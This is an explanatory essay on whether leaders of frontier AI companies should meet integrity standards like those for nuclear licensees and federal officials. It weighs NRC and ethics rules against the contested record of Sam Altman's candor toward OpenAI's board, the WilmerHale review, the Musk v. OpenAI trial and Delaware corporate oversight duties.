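# Should leaders of frontier AI companies meet integrity standards like those for public officials or nuclear operators?

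## What is being asked of AI leaders, and what nuclear plants and public offices require

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, nobody needs a license to run one. The chief executive answers to a board, investors and the courts, much as the head of a carmaker does. Some watchdog groups, former directors and former employees argue that this is too little for people who control a potentially dangerous technology. They want an integrity standard, meaning a requirement on honesty, reliability or conflicts of interest that a person must meet to hold a post, with a way of checking it and a penalty for failing. A conflict of interest is a financial or personal stake that could sway a decision someone makes on behalf of others. American law already sets such requirements for nuclear plants and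 public office, and people who want a standard for AI often have those in mind.

### The demand and the case against it

Two US nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, set out the demand in *The OpenAI Files* (2025), published on June 18. Their concerns cover four areas of OpenAI's conduct, namely its restructuring, the integrity of its chief executive, Sam Altman, its transparency and safety practices, and conflicts of interest. According to the launch press release, The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the evidence comes from more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. In Fortune, Nolan (2025), *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, described a compilation of legal complaints, social media posts, open letters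 and press reports, much of which had already appeared in the media. The compilation is only as reliable as those originals, and if several outlets took a charge from the same former employee, it still has only one witness. The two groups are campaigners, though they state that they took no money or help from any competitor of OpenAI. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

The groups propose that the standard for leaders "should be unusually high" and that companies vet them "for integrity and conflicts of interest". OpenAI forecasts that technology able to automate most human labor may be a few years away, and the groups argue that if this is right, the people in charge must be fit for a project of that size. Someone who thinks OpenAI exaggerates has less reason to agree.

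OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to make sure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns at 100 times their money. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The company reinstated him within five days, after a revolt by its employees. In an October 2025 recapitalization, the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to a 2026 New Yorker investigation quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the company, and all but one of its directors also sit on the for-profit board.

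Altman accepts at least part of the premise. In an exchange in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Video News Clips*, he said that "it's incredibly important that people building AI are high integrity, trustworthy people". When The New Yorker's reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, asked him in 2026 whether his job carries an elevated requirement of integrity, he hedged at first and later sent them a yes. But an executive can agree that the job demands unusual integrity and still think his own board should judge whether he has it.

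Many people in business would reject the premise, because they see AI as one of many industries with large effects. Carmakers and software firms can also hurt millions of people, and society judges their leaders by results. Directors and officers already owe a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the organization they serve. Boards observe chief executives closely and can dismiss them, investors can withhold money, and prosecutors can charge fraud. In their view, an outside test of character would add little to what these people know, and it would give whoever ran it a veto over who leads a very powerful industry, which a government could use against its critics.

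Another objection is that character is a poor guide to safety. An honest executive can make a reckless decision and an evasive one may run a careful laboratory, so a regulator would do better to test the models. Integrity also has no cutoff like the one for blood alcohol, and vetting might favor smooth people over people with enemies.

These objections are serious, and the last one applies to every scheme described below. But judging by results works only if the results arrive in time. A carmaker can recall a faulty brake, but if an AI system could do irreversible damage, directors and regulators have to act beforehand. They must rely on forecasts and test results that mostly come from the company, so safety depends partly on the truthfulness of the people supplying them. Nuclear regulation has been based on that assumption for decades.

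### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civil reactors in the United States. Four of its rules relate to honesty and reliability, and they cover different people.

| Rule | What it requires | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR Part 26 | Fitness for duty: drug and alcohol testing, limits on fatigue | Mainly people with unescorted access to a plant's protected areas, and staff of its emergency centers |
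| 10 CFR 73.56 | Background and psychological screening | People with unescorted access, and people who could affect plant safety or security electronically |
| 10 CFR 50.9 | Complete and accurate information for the NRC | The company that holds or seeks the license |
| 10 CFR 50.5 | No deliberate misconduct | The company, its employees and many contractors, executives included |

A fitness-for-duty program is meant to give reasonable assurance that people are "trustworthy, reliable, and not under the influence" of any substance, according to NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule that also summarizes the existing one. Plants test workers before granting access, at random, after certain events and whenever a supervisor has cause. The law firm Pillsbury puts the current random testing rate at 50 percent of the covered workforce a year. A worker loses access for at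 least 14 days after a first confirmed positive, and permanently for tampering with a sample or refusing to give one. Part 26 therefore punishes cheating on the test far more heavily than failing it, which is its most relevant detail for a debate about candor.

In 2025, 1,174 nuclear plant workers failed drug or alcohol tests, the highest total in five years, according to an NRC presentation cited in *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026). The count alone doesn't show whether drug use rose or plants tested more people.

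Screening under section 73.56 covers more of a person's life. The plant verifies identity, employment and education, checks credit history, asks others about the applicant's character and reputation, and sends fingerprints to the FBI for a criminal history check. A psychologist or psychiatrist assesses the applicant with a standardized test and, if the scores warrant it, an interview. Afterwards, supervisors watch for changes in behavior, workers must report their own arrests, and the plant repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years.

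Very little of this applies to the head of a utility. A chief executive who works at headquarters and visits the reactor with an escort can fall outside both programs, while one who holds an unescorted badge goes through the same screening as a welder. "Nuclear operator" can mean either the company or the person at the controls. The person at the controls also needs a personal license, which requires passing an exam and meeting medical requirements. Asking AI executives to meet the standard for nuclear operators therefore means asking them to meet a standard that nuclear executives themselves often do not meet.

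The accuracy rule, section 50.9, reaches higher because it binds the company. Information a licensee gives the NRC must be complete and accurate in all material respects. If the licensee identifies information as having a significant implication for public health and safety or national security, it must also volunteer that information within two working days. This is close to a legal definition of candor, which means telling overseers what they need to know, accurately and without being asked. But a company breaches the duty to volunteer information only if it has recognized the information's significance, so managers who avoid drawing that conclusion may also avoid a violation.

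Section 50.5 forbids individuals to deliberately cause a violation or to submit information they know is incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the NRC. The NRC can issue an order barring violators from licensed work for years, whether they are vice presidents or technicians. The rule applies only after the event and requires proof of intent, so it doesn't cover a manager who is merely careless with facts.

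The NRC is now moving to loosen its screening rules. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 directed the agency to revise its regulations wholesale, and in June 2026 it proposed changes to Part 26 and the access rules. As Pillsbury explains, random testing would fall to 25 percent a year for plant employees outside critical safety and security jobs and stay at 50 percent for contractors and employees in those jobs. Refresher training would take place every two years instead of every year. Plants would have to report a supervisor's serious violation within 24 hours only if that supervisor's work matters to safety or security. The NRC estimates that the package, which also covers guards and spent fuel, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. A separate proposal would let the operators of some very small reactors design their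 own fitness-for-duty programs if no credible human error could expose anyone to more than a low dose of radiation, or if the reactor would stay below that dose without human action.

None of these changes was in force at the start of December 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists January 12, 2027 as the expected date for the final security and fitness rule, and dates in February and March for broader revisions of reactor licensing. The NRC wants to focus its scrutiny on roles in which a person's failure would do the most harm. Both sides of the AI debate can use that principle, because it supports checking a handful of people at an AI company closely and leaving most of the staff alone, but also requires someone to show which decisions at the company are dangerous.

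### When the regulator judged top management

The Atomic Energy Act also lets the NRC examine an applicant's character before granting a license, a power older than any of these rules. The longest test of that power followed the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the core of Unit 2 partly melted in March 1979. Unit 1 was undamaged and already shut down for refueling. The NRC ordered it to stay shut and held hearings on several matters, including whether its managers were fit to run it.

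The record grew worse as the hearings went on. In 1981 operators at Unit 1 cheated on licensing examinations. In 1984 the utility, Metropolitan Edison, pleaded guilty to one criminal count and no contest to six others over leak tests at Unit 2 before the accident. The commissioners nevertheless voted four to one in May 1985 to let Unit 1 restart. They asked whether there was reasonable assurance that the licensee had sufficient character to operate the plant safely and within the rules. They considered only conduct that bore on candor, truthfulness, willingness to follow regulations or acceptance of responsibility for public safety. They looked at the pattern over time, including what the company had done to correct itself. By then it had reorganized its nuclear business and moved people connected with the misconduct away from Unit 1.

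This partly answers the complaint that nobody can define integrity. The commissioners wrote a workable definition, tied it to the hazard and left out private life. But the process took six years and ended with permission being granted. The commissioners were also judging an organization, which can replace its managers and keep operating, whereas a chief executive whose honesty is in doubt cannot reform himself that way.

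In another case, inspectors found serious quality-control failures during construction of the South Texas nuclear plant. The NRC stated in 1980 that it could refuse a company a license solely for abdicating responsibility or knowledge, so managers could not defend themselves by showing that they had left everything to a contractor. Houston Lighting & Power, the utility in charge, replaced its main contractor and eventually got its license. In both cases the regulator had leverage because the reactor could not run without its permission, whereas AI companies release models without any comparable license.

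### Public office

The rules for senior federal officials deal mostly with money. The Ethics in Government Act of 1978 requires them to publish their assets, debts, income and outside positions when they take office, every year while they serve and when they leave. The forms also cover much of what a spouse owns, and give values in broad ranges. Disclosure lets ethics officers, journalists and opponents spot conflicts of interest, but it doesn't by itself forbid anything.

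A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars an executive-branch official from taking part personally and substantially in a particular government matter that would affect his own financial interests. It also covers the interests of his spouse, his minor child, an outside organization he serves as a director or employee, and a prospective employer with whom he is negotiating. The government does not have to prove that the stake changed the decision. The maximum prison term is one year, or five years for a willful violation. Officials usually comply by selling the asset or by recusal, which means staying out of the decision.

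Section 208 has wide gaps. It covers only a "particular matter", which leaves out broad policy that affects the whole economy. Regulations exempt small shareholdings and diversified funds, and the official who appointed someone can grant a waiver after deciding that the person's financial interest is too small to affect their integrity. A companion section, 18 U.S.C. 202, exempts the President, the Vice President, members of Congress and federal judges from section 208. Judges have their own recusal law, and voters can remove the elected officials, at least in principle. Still, the President, who has the most power in the system, is exempt from its strictest conflict rule, which weakens any simple appeal to "the standard for public officials".

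The main law on honesty is 18 U.S.C. 1001, which makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within federal jurisdiction, even when not under oath. The penalty is up to five years in prison. The law applies to private citizens as well as officials, so an AI executive who lies to a federal agency already risks prosecution. It generally doesn't cover lies to the executive's own board or to the public. It often doesn't cover silence either, because concealment is a crime under this law only where another rule creates a duty to disclose, as 10 C.F.R. 50.9 does for nuclear licensees.

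Senate confirmation is the closest the American government comes to vetting a leader in advance. Nominees for cabinet posts and the heads of major agencies normally go through an FBI background investigation, file a financial disclosure, sign an agreement on which assets they will sell, and answer a committee's questions in public before the Senate votes. Senators may reject a nominee for dishonesty, but they don't have to, and party loyalty often decides the result. Acting officials can serve for months without a vote, and White House advisers don't need one. Confirmation also happens only once. If a senator later learns that a nominee misled the committee, the senator can call hearings, but only the President or Congress, through impeachment, can remove the official.

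### Public trust

Polling suggests that many Americans share the watchdogs' unease. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and about 1,000 AI experts around the same time. Fifty-nine percent of the public and 55 percent of the experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The question was about companies, so it measures trust in their executives only indirectly. Sixty-two percent of the public and 53 percent of the experts also had little or no confidence that the government, the most obvious enforcer of a stricter standard, would regulate AI effectively.

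## Finding out whether a chief executive has been candid: the OpenAI record

An integrity standard works only if someone can find out whether an executive has been candid. Most of the available evidence concerns Sam Altman. Directors and executives at OpenAI privately gathered accusations against him in 2023. A law firm then reviewed the matter for a new board, journalists investigated it with their own sources, and in 2026 witnesses testified about it under oath. Altman denies that he tried to deceive the board.

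### The board's case

The board that fired Altman in November 2023 gave the public almost no detail. Four of its six members voted him out: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

Toner gave specifics on a TED podcast in May 2024. She said the directors had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and that Altman had not told them he owned the company's startup fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Toner had co-written a research paper that compared OpenAI's conduct unfavorably with Anthropic's, and she said Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. In The Economist the same month, she and McCauley wrote that several senior leaders had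 privately accused Altman of cultivating "a toxic culture of lying".

Altman said he disagreed "very significantly" with Toner's recollection. He had already apologized in March 2024 for how he handled a dispute with a former director, saying he should have shown "more grace and care", but he did not admit to lying.

The incidents vary in seriousness. Even if Altman should have told the directors about ChatGPT's launch, his omission is easy to explain innocently. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, so he may have thought the launch too minor to mention. A false statement about safety reviews would be more serious, because directors have few other ways to learn whether a review took place. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, described one in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman. She reported that in the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint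 OpenAI-Microsoft safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one.

Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. A director heard about it from an employee in a hallway, after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft later confirmed to The New York Times that it had run early tests without the joint board's review, but the case against Altman also depends on what he knew when he met the directors.

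Sutskever made the longest written case against Altman. When the directors asked him for evidence, he wrote a document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. It was 52 pages long, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The New Yorker put his memos at roughly seventy pages in all, possibly because it also counted a separate memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

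Many of the screenshots in the document came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. In one episode, according to Hagey, Altman told Murati that the legal department had decided a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, who was confused about where Altman had got that impression. A third person could check this claim, which makes it more useful than a complaint about Altman's tone or motives. Still, Altman could have misunderstood something a lawyer told him.

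In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever acknowledged that he had relied heavily on Murati and had not checked some of her accounts with the people they concerned. He never showed Altman the document because he feared that Altman would make the discussions disappear. That fear is understandable if the accusations were true, but withholding the document meant that the directors voted on accusations Altman had not answered.

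### What a pattern can prove

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz obtained Sutskever's memos for their 2026 New Yorker article, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* They also drew on notes by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. They reported that neither the memos nor the notes contain a smoking gun. Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that a simple enough smoking gun would have become public long ago, and that the memos document a pattern of behavior.

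Some of the examples are trivial. Colleagues recalled that Altman claimed to have been a champion table tennis player but was one of the worst in the office. Altman said the claim was probably a joke. A more serious example involves Amodei and his sister, who also worked at OpenAI. Someone present said that Altman accused the two of working against him and named another executive as his source, that the executive came in and denied saying it, and that Altman then denied attributing it to him. Altman told the reporters that he avoids conflict and has been a people pleaser, and that he has changed over time.

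To prove a lie, an investigator must show that a statement was false, that the speaker knew it was false and that he meant the listener to believe it. One proven lie can justify a penalty, though it reveals little about how often the person lies. A long list of doubtful incidents may reveal a habit even though each incident has an innocent explanation, but it is a weaker basis for a penalty.

Suppose a director is deciding whether an executive habitually misleads people or is merely hurried and forgetful. An incident that is twice as likely if he habitually misleads people doubles the odds that he does. Ten such incidents, if independent, double the odds ten times, multiplying them by 1,024. But if all ten reached the director through one colleague who had misjudged the executive, they may justify little more than a single doubling. So it matters a great deal that Sutskever relied on Murati.

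How the evidence was selected also matters. Sutskever spent about a year collecting material on Altman, who spoke to hundreds of people about a fast-changing business. Nobody has compiled a comparable file on other chief executives, so it is hard to say how unusual Altman's is.

Farrow and Marantz partly address the first problem by drawing on far more than one informant. They spoke to more than a hundred people close to Altman, and Farrow said a majority of their sources had found that they could not rely on what Altman told them. But people in a small industry repeat one another's stories, and some had reasons to harm him. Farrow said that rivals had circulated damaging claims about Altman for which months of reporting turned up no evidence. He said some of these claims came from intermediaries paid by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. Musk declined to be interviewed,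 though other intermediaries of his answered some of the claims. Farrow came away thinking that Altman is not a villain and often believes what he is saying at the time.

If Farrow is right, many of the false statements were not strictly lies. A board might still conclude that it could not work with the chief executive, because directors who cannot rely on his account of a safety review cannot oversee him, whatever his intentions. The NRC's separate rules on accuracy and on deliberate misconduct reflect the same distinction between false statements and lies.

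### The WilmerHale review

A committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the first outside examination, which began within weeks of Altman's return. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, according to OpenAI (2023). Neither man had sat on the board that fired Altman, but both had joined under the agreement that brought him back, and a damning result would have reopened a crisis in which the company had nearly lost its staff.

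WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with former directors and OpenAI executives. In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary of a few paragraphs. The firm attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor announced that the new board had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders, and Altman rejoined the board.

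The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" falls short of an acquittal, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for many reasons that do not oblige it to. The lawyers also concluded that the old board's public statement, which said Altman had not been consistently candid, accurately recounted its reasons. That means the directors were honest about why they acted, but not necessarily right about him. The summary contains no finding on any particular statement Altman made.

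Other findings help Altman. WilmerHale faulted the old board for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. It also found that the directors had not acted out of worry about whether OpenAI's products were safe and secure, how fast the company was developing them, the state of its finances or what it had told investors and customers. Taylor told reporters it was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman" (OODA Loop, 2024). The finding on safety is compatible with Toner's complaint about safety processes, because a director can object to receiving false information about a review without believing that the product is dangerous.

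OODA Loop, like other outlets at the time, referred to an unpublished investigation report. The New Yorker later found that WilmerHale had produced no written report. Companies sometimes prefer oral findings because people suing them could obtain a document, so the lack of a report is only weak evidence that the lawyers found something damaging. But without one, outsiders and future directors can't check which incidents the lawyers examined or how they resolved conflicting accounts.

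People close to the inquiry criticized it to The New Yorker, while its lawyers and Taylor defended it. Toner and McCauley had objected from the start, saying on the day of the announcement that they had told the investigators "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". In their Economist article, they added that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify its conclusion. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI. They wrote that after six months of almost daily contact with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues".

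The later directors' testimony deserves some weight because they oversaw Altman and could compare what he told them with what they learned elsewhere. But it covers a period when he knew directors were watching his candor closely, and it cannot establish what he told their predecessors.

### Two books

Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* both appeared in May 2025, and each author interviewed more than 200 people. Altman sat for interviews with Hagey. OpenAI did not cooperate with Hao, although Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* notes that she had been one of the few journalists allowed inside the company in its early years. Before publication, Altman wrote that no book would get everything right but that Hagey was at least trying to.

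Hagey reported most of the incidents that can be checked, including the three GPT-4 additions and the conversation about GPT-4 Turbo. She also reported that when Murati criticized Altman's management, he responded by bringing the head of human resources to their one-on-one meetings for weeks, until Murati told him she did not plan to share her feedback with the board. If this account is accurate, it bears indirectly on candor, since directors depend on executives who feel free to speak to them. But bringing in human resources is also an ordinary response to a strained working relationship.

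Because she was writing a biography, Hagey could look beyond OpenAI. She and colleagues at The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2023 that senior employees at Loopt, Altman's first company, twice urged its directors to remove him over what they called deceptive and chaotic behavior. These complaints came from a different workplace years earlier, so they are more independent of Murati's screenshots than anything said at OpenAI. But Loopt's directors heard them and kept Altman both times, which counts in his favor.

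Hao does more to explain why the complaints led to a revolt. She reported that Murati told directors she did not feel comfortable with Altman leading the company to artificial general intelligence, and that Sutskever said Altman should not have "the finger on the button". In her account, the executives were judging Altman against the power they expected the technology to give him, so conduct that another company might have tolerated looked disqualifying. Hao is also far more critical of the whole enterprise than Hagey, who focuses on Altman's character and his gift for persuading people. Hao sees the firing as a struggle inside a tiny group that should never have held so much power, and believes that replacing Altman with another member of it would have solved little.

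The two authors agree on the outline of events, but this is weaker corroboration than it looks because both were reconstructing conversations among perhaps a dozen people, many of whom probably spoke to both of them or had spoken to the directors in 2023. Anonymous sources also run little risk if they exaggerate.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Witnesses in court can be cross-examined, and they risk a perjury charge if they lie. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission he had supported with about $38 million. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026.

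Sutskever testified on May 11 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote and had spent about that long gathering evidence, according to Reuters. He said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe artificial general intelligence. Critics of the firing had often pointed out that Sutskever changed sides within days and signed the letter calling for Altman's return. He testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed, CBS News reported, and he did not withdraw his accusation against Altman.

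Toner told the court by video that there was "no one single cause" for the firing. She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley also testified, and both former directors' accounts largely matched what they had published two years earlier. That consistency suggests they were sincere, but their testimony added few new facts.

Murati said in a video deposition that Altman had sowed distrust among top executives and deceived senior leaders, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. She also acknowledged that she had wanted him to stay on as chief executive because she thought the company was at risk of falling apart. This makes it less likely that she invented the complaints to get rid of him. It also suggests that, despite knowing the evidence firsthand, she did not think it required his dismissal, at least not in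 the way the board did it.

Altman testified on May 12. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", blamed the firing partly on misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. His denial concerned intent, while the former directors mostly complained about how his conduct affected their ability to oversee him, so a court could accept much of what both sides said.

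Musk separately accused Altman and others of not being honest with him about their plans for the nonprofit, according to The Citizen's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission* (2026). He conceded that he had known about early discussions of a for-profit company, but said Altman had reassured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Altman countered that in 2017 Musk himself had demanded complete control of a proposed for-profit subsidiary, Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports.

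Nearly all these witnesses had something at stake. Musk owns xAI, a direct competitor, and asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. The defendants said his real motive was to help xAI. Murati and Sutskever both left in 2024 and founded AI companies. Sutskever still holds an OpenAI stake that he valued at about $7 billion, so he could lose a lot of money if the company were damaged. Toner and McCauley had no rival business to promote, but they were defending the most criticized decision of their careers, and Altman was defending his job. Sutskever confirmed that after the firing the remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. These talks took place after the vote and do not show that a merger was the reason for it, though some of Altman's supporters see them as a sign of the board's real aims.

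The jury did not have to choose among them because it found, on May 18, that Musk had sued too late. Its nine members deliberated for less than two hours. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted the finding the same day and dismissed the claims, as described in OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026). When the judge said that substantial evidence supported the verdict, she was referring to the finding that he had sued too late.

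Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled whether Altman had been candid with his board. Days before the trial, Musk had dropped his fraud claims, which were the ones most directly about deliberate deception. The remaining claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, concerned promises made to a donor and what the founders later gained. The jury could have decided both without deciding whether Altman misled Toner about a safety review. The documents did not make the question easy either. After two weeks of testimony, the Bloomberg Law column *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) said that no smoking-gun document, text message or contract had emerged.

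Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His lawyers were preparing it in late May, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). The appeal would center on whether he had sued in time, and the charitable-trust claims could be decided on their merits only if he won. His antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft remained open, but they concern competition for investment, so a court would have little reason to rule on what Altman told his directors.

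## Testing the checks inside the company: boards, investors and conflict-of-interest rules

People who think ordinary governance is enough usually have in mind a board that can dismiss the chief executive, the legal duties that directors and officers already owe, and rules on conflicts of interest. OpenAI's recent history is at least a partial test of each.

### How the dismissal came undone

In November 2023, the nonprofit's directors alone decided who ran OpenAI. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion but had no vote on the board, and it learned that Sam Altman would be fired only moments beforehand. Investors and employees could not overrule the directors, but they could leave OpenAI.

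The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Many employees stood to make millions of dollars. Within hours of the firing on Friday, November 17, Thrive paused the purchase and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. Weekend talks failed, and on Sunday night the board named Emmett Shear, a former head of Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. On Monday, OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed.

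Late on Tuesday the directors gave way. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Altman had proposed a board of D'Angelo, Taylor and Summers in a text to Nadella, with Taylor to handle the investigation. But Altman didn't regain his board seat until March 2024, and the departing directors got the outside inquiry they had demanded.

Altman's backers had reasons besides money. The board had followed legal advice to keep its public statement vague, and Nadella later said he couldn't get an explanation from anybody. Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director who had invested in OpenAI, looked for embezzlement or sexual harassment and found nothing. The employees complained in their letter that the directors had never supplied written evidence. They also wrote that the directors had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent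 with its mission. That position is coherent for a nonprofit with a duty to humanity, but it was unlikely to reassure people about to lose their jobs. Even Sutskever and Murati signed, fearing the company would collapse. The number of signatures probably overstates the enthusiasm, since colleagues called some people who hesitated and implored them to sign.

A better organized board might have won, so the episode doesn't prove that AI companies' boards can't dismiss their chief executives. These directors had no settled successor, had not prepared their largest partner and made almost no public case. But an AI company's value, unlike a nuclear plant's, lies largely in a few hundred people whom a rival can hire within days. That gives employees and investors something close to a veto, and in 2023 both groups had a financial reason to use it.

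### The rebuilt board

In March 2024 OpenAI added three directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who then ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. The board also adopted new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and more committees, including one on the company's mission. A larger board with more corporate experience is less likely to dismiss a chief executive without a plan, but it is harder to tell whether such a board is more likely to stand up to a chief executive. Simo later took a senior executive job at OpenAI under Altman, which ended her independence from management.

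Since the October 2025 recapitalization, the OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. This is formally a second check, but the two boards overlap almost completely, and Taylor chairs both, as ABC7 News noted during the Musk trial. If the company's board misjudged an executive, nearly the same people would have to correct the mistake. A wholly separate Foundation board, however, would see less of the business and depend more on what executives told it. Critics doubt that the nonprofit exercises real control. The consumer group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

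### What the law demands of directors

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where courts apply the business judgment rule. Under this rule, courts presume that directors were adequately informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who wants a judge to look further must first produce evidence of a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence. The rule gives a board the same protection whether it keeps or fires a chief executive it has doubts about.

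A line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996 adds a duty to monitor. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting on central risks, or if they consciously ignore warnings from that system. For years almost every such claim failed. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell because the board had no process for overseeing food safety. The company's contaminated products had killed three people. In 2021 a lower court let a similar suit proceed against directors of Boeing, where no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and two crashes had killed 346 people. That case settled for $237.5 million.

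By analogy, a frontier AI company's directors would be taking a legal risk if they had no system for hearing about dangerous models. But a board with a safety committee that meets and keeps minutes has probably satisfied most of its oversight duty, even if its decisions are poor. If an executive misleads that committee, the executive might be liable, but the directors are unlikely to be liable for warnings they never received. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers also owe a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warning signs to their superiors or the board. So Delaware already has something like a candor rule for executives, but it is hard to enforce. The board normally decides whether the company sues its own officers, and a shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must first show that the directors can't be trusted with that decision.

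Scholars disagree about how much this duty can do. In *A New Caremark Era* (2021), the law professor Roy Shapira argued that it had gained force, largely because courts were letting shareholders inspect internal documents before suing. Delaware's legislature weakened that mechanism in March 2025 by limiting inspection mostly to formal records such as minutes and board papers. In *Don't Compound the Caremark Mistake* (2022), Stephen Bainbridge of UCLA argued that the duty should not extend beyond legal compliance to wider social and environmental risks. On that view, the duty would not cover many AI hazards, because few statutes address them.

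Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' returns, the company's stated purpose and the interests of the people it materially affects. They satisfy this duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. Members of the public can't sue to enforce the duty, but shareholders of an unlisted company can if together they hold at least 2 percent of its shares. At OpenAI's spring 2026 valuation of about $850 billion, that stake would be worth about $17 billion. Once a company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough.

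Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined the charters of leading public benefit corporations in *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021). They found most of the stated purposes too vague to have legal significance, and noted that shareholders keep control much as they do in an ordinary company. OpenAI's charter goes further than most on safety and security issues. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns, when deciding these issues. This prevents them from weighing returns against the mission where doing so would cause the most harm, but someone still has to decide which issues count as safety issues.

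In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School concluded from the 2023 firing that it will be hard to restrain the profit motive even with creative structures. John Morley of Yale Law School and two practicing lawyers, who all helped Anthropic design its Long-Term Benefit Trust, were more hopeful about the company. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the trust gains the power to elect a majority of its directors. Morley and his coauthors accepted that the public benefit form alone lets directors act for the public without making them answer to it, and they thought the trust would add that accountability. Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, favor a mandatory board committee on security and safety at AI startups. Such a committee would help with failures like those at Blue Bell and Boeing, where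 nobody on the board was responsible for overseeing the danger, but it would do less about an executive who controls what the committee hears.

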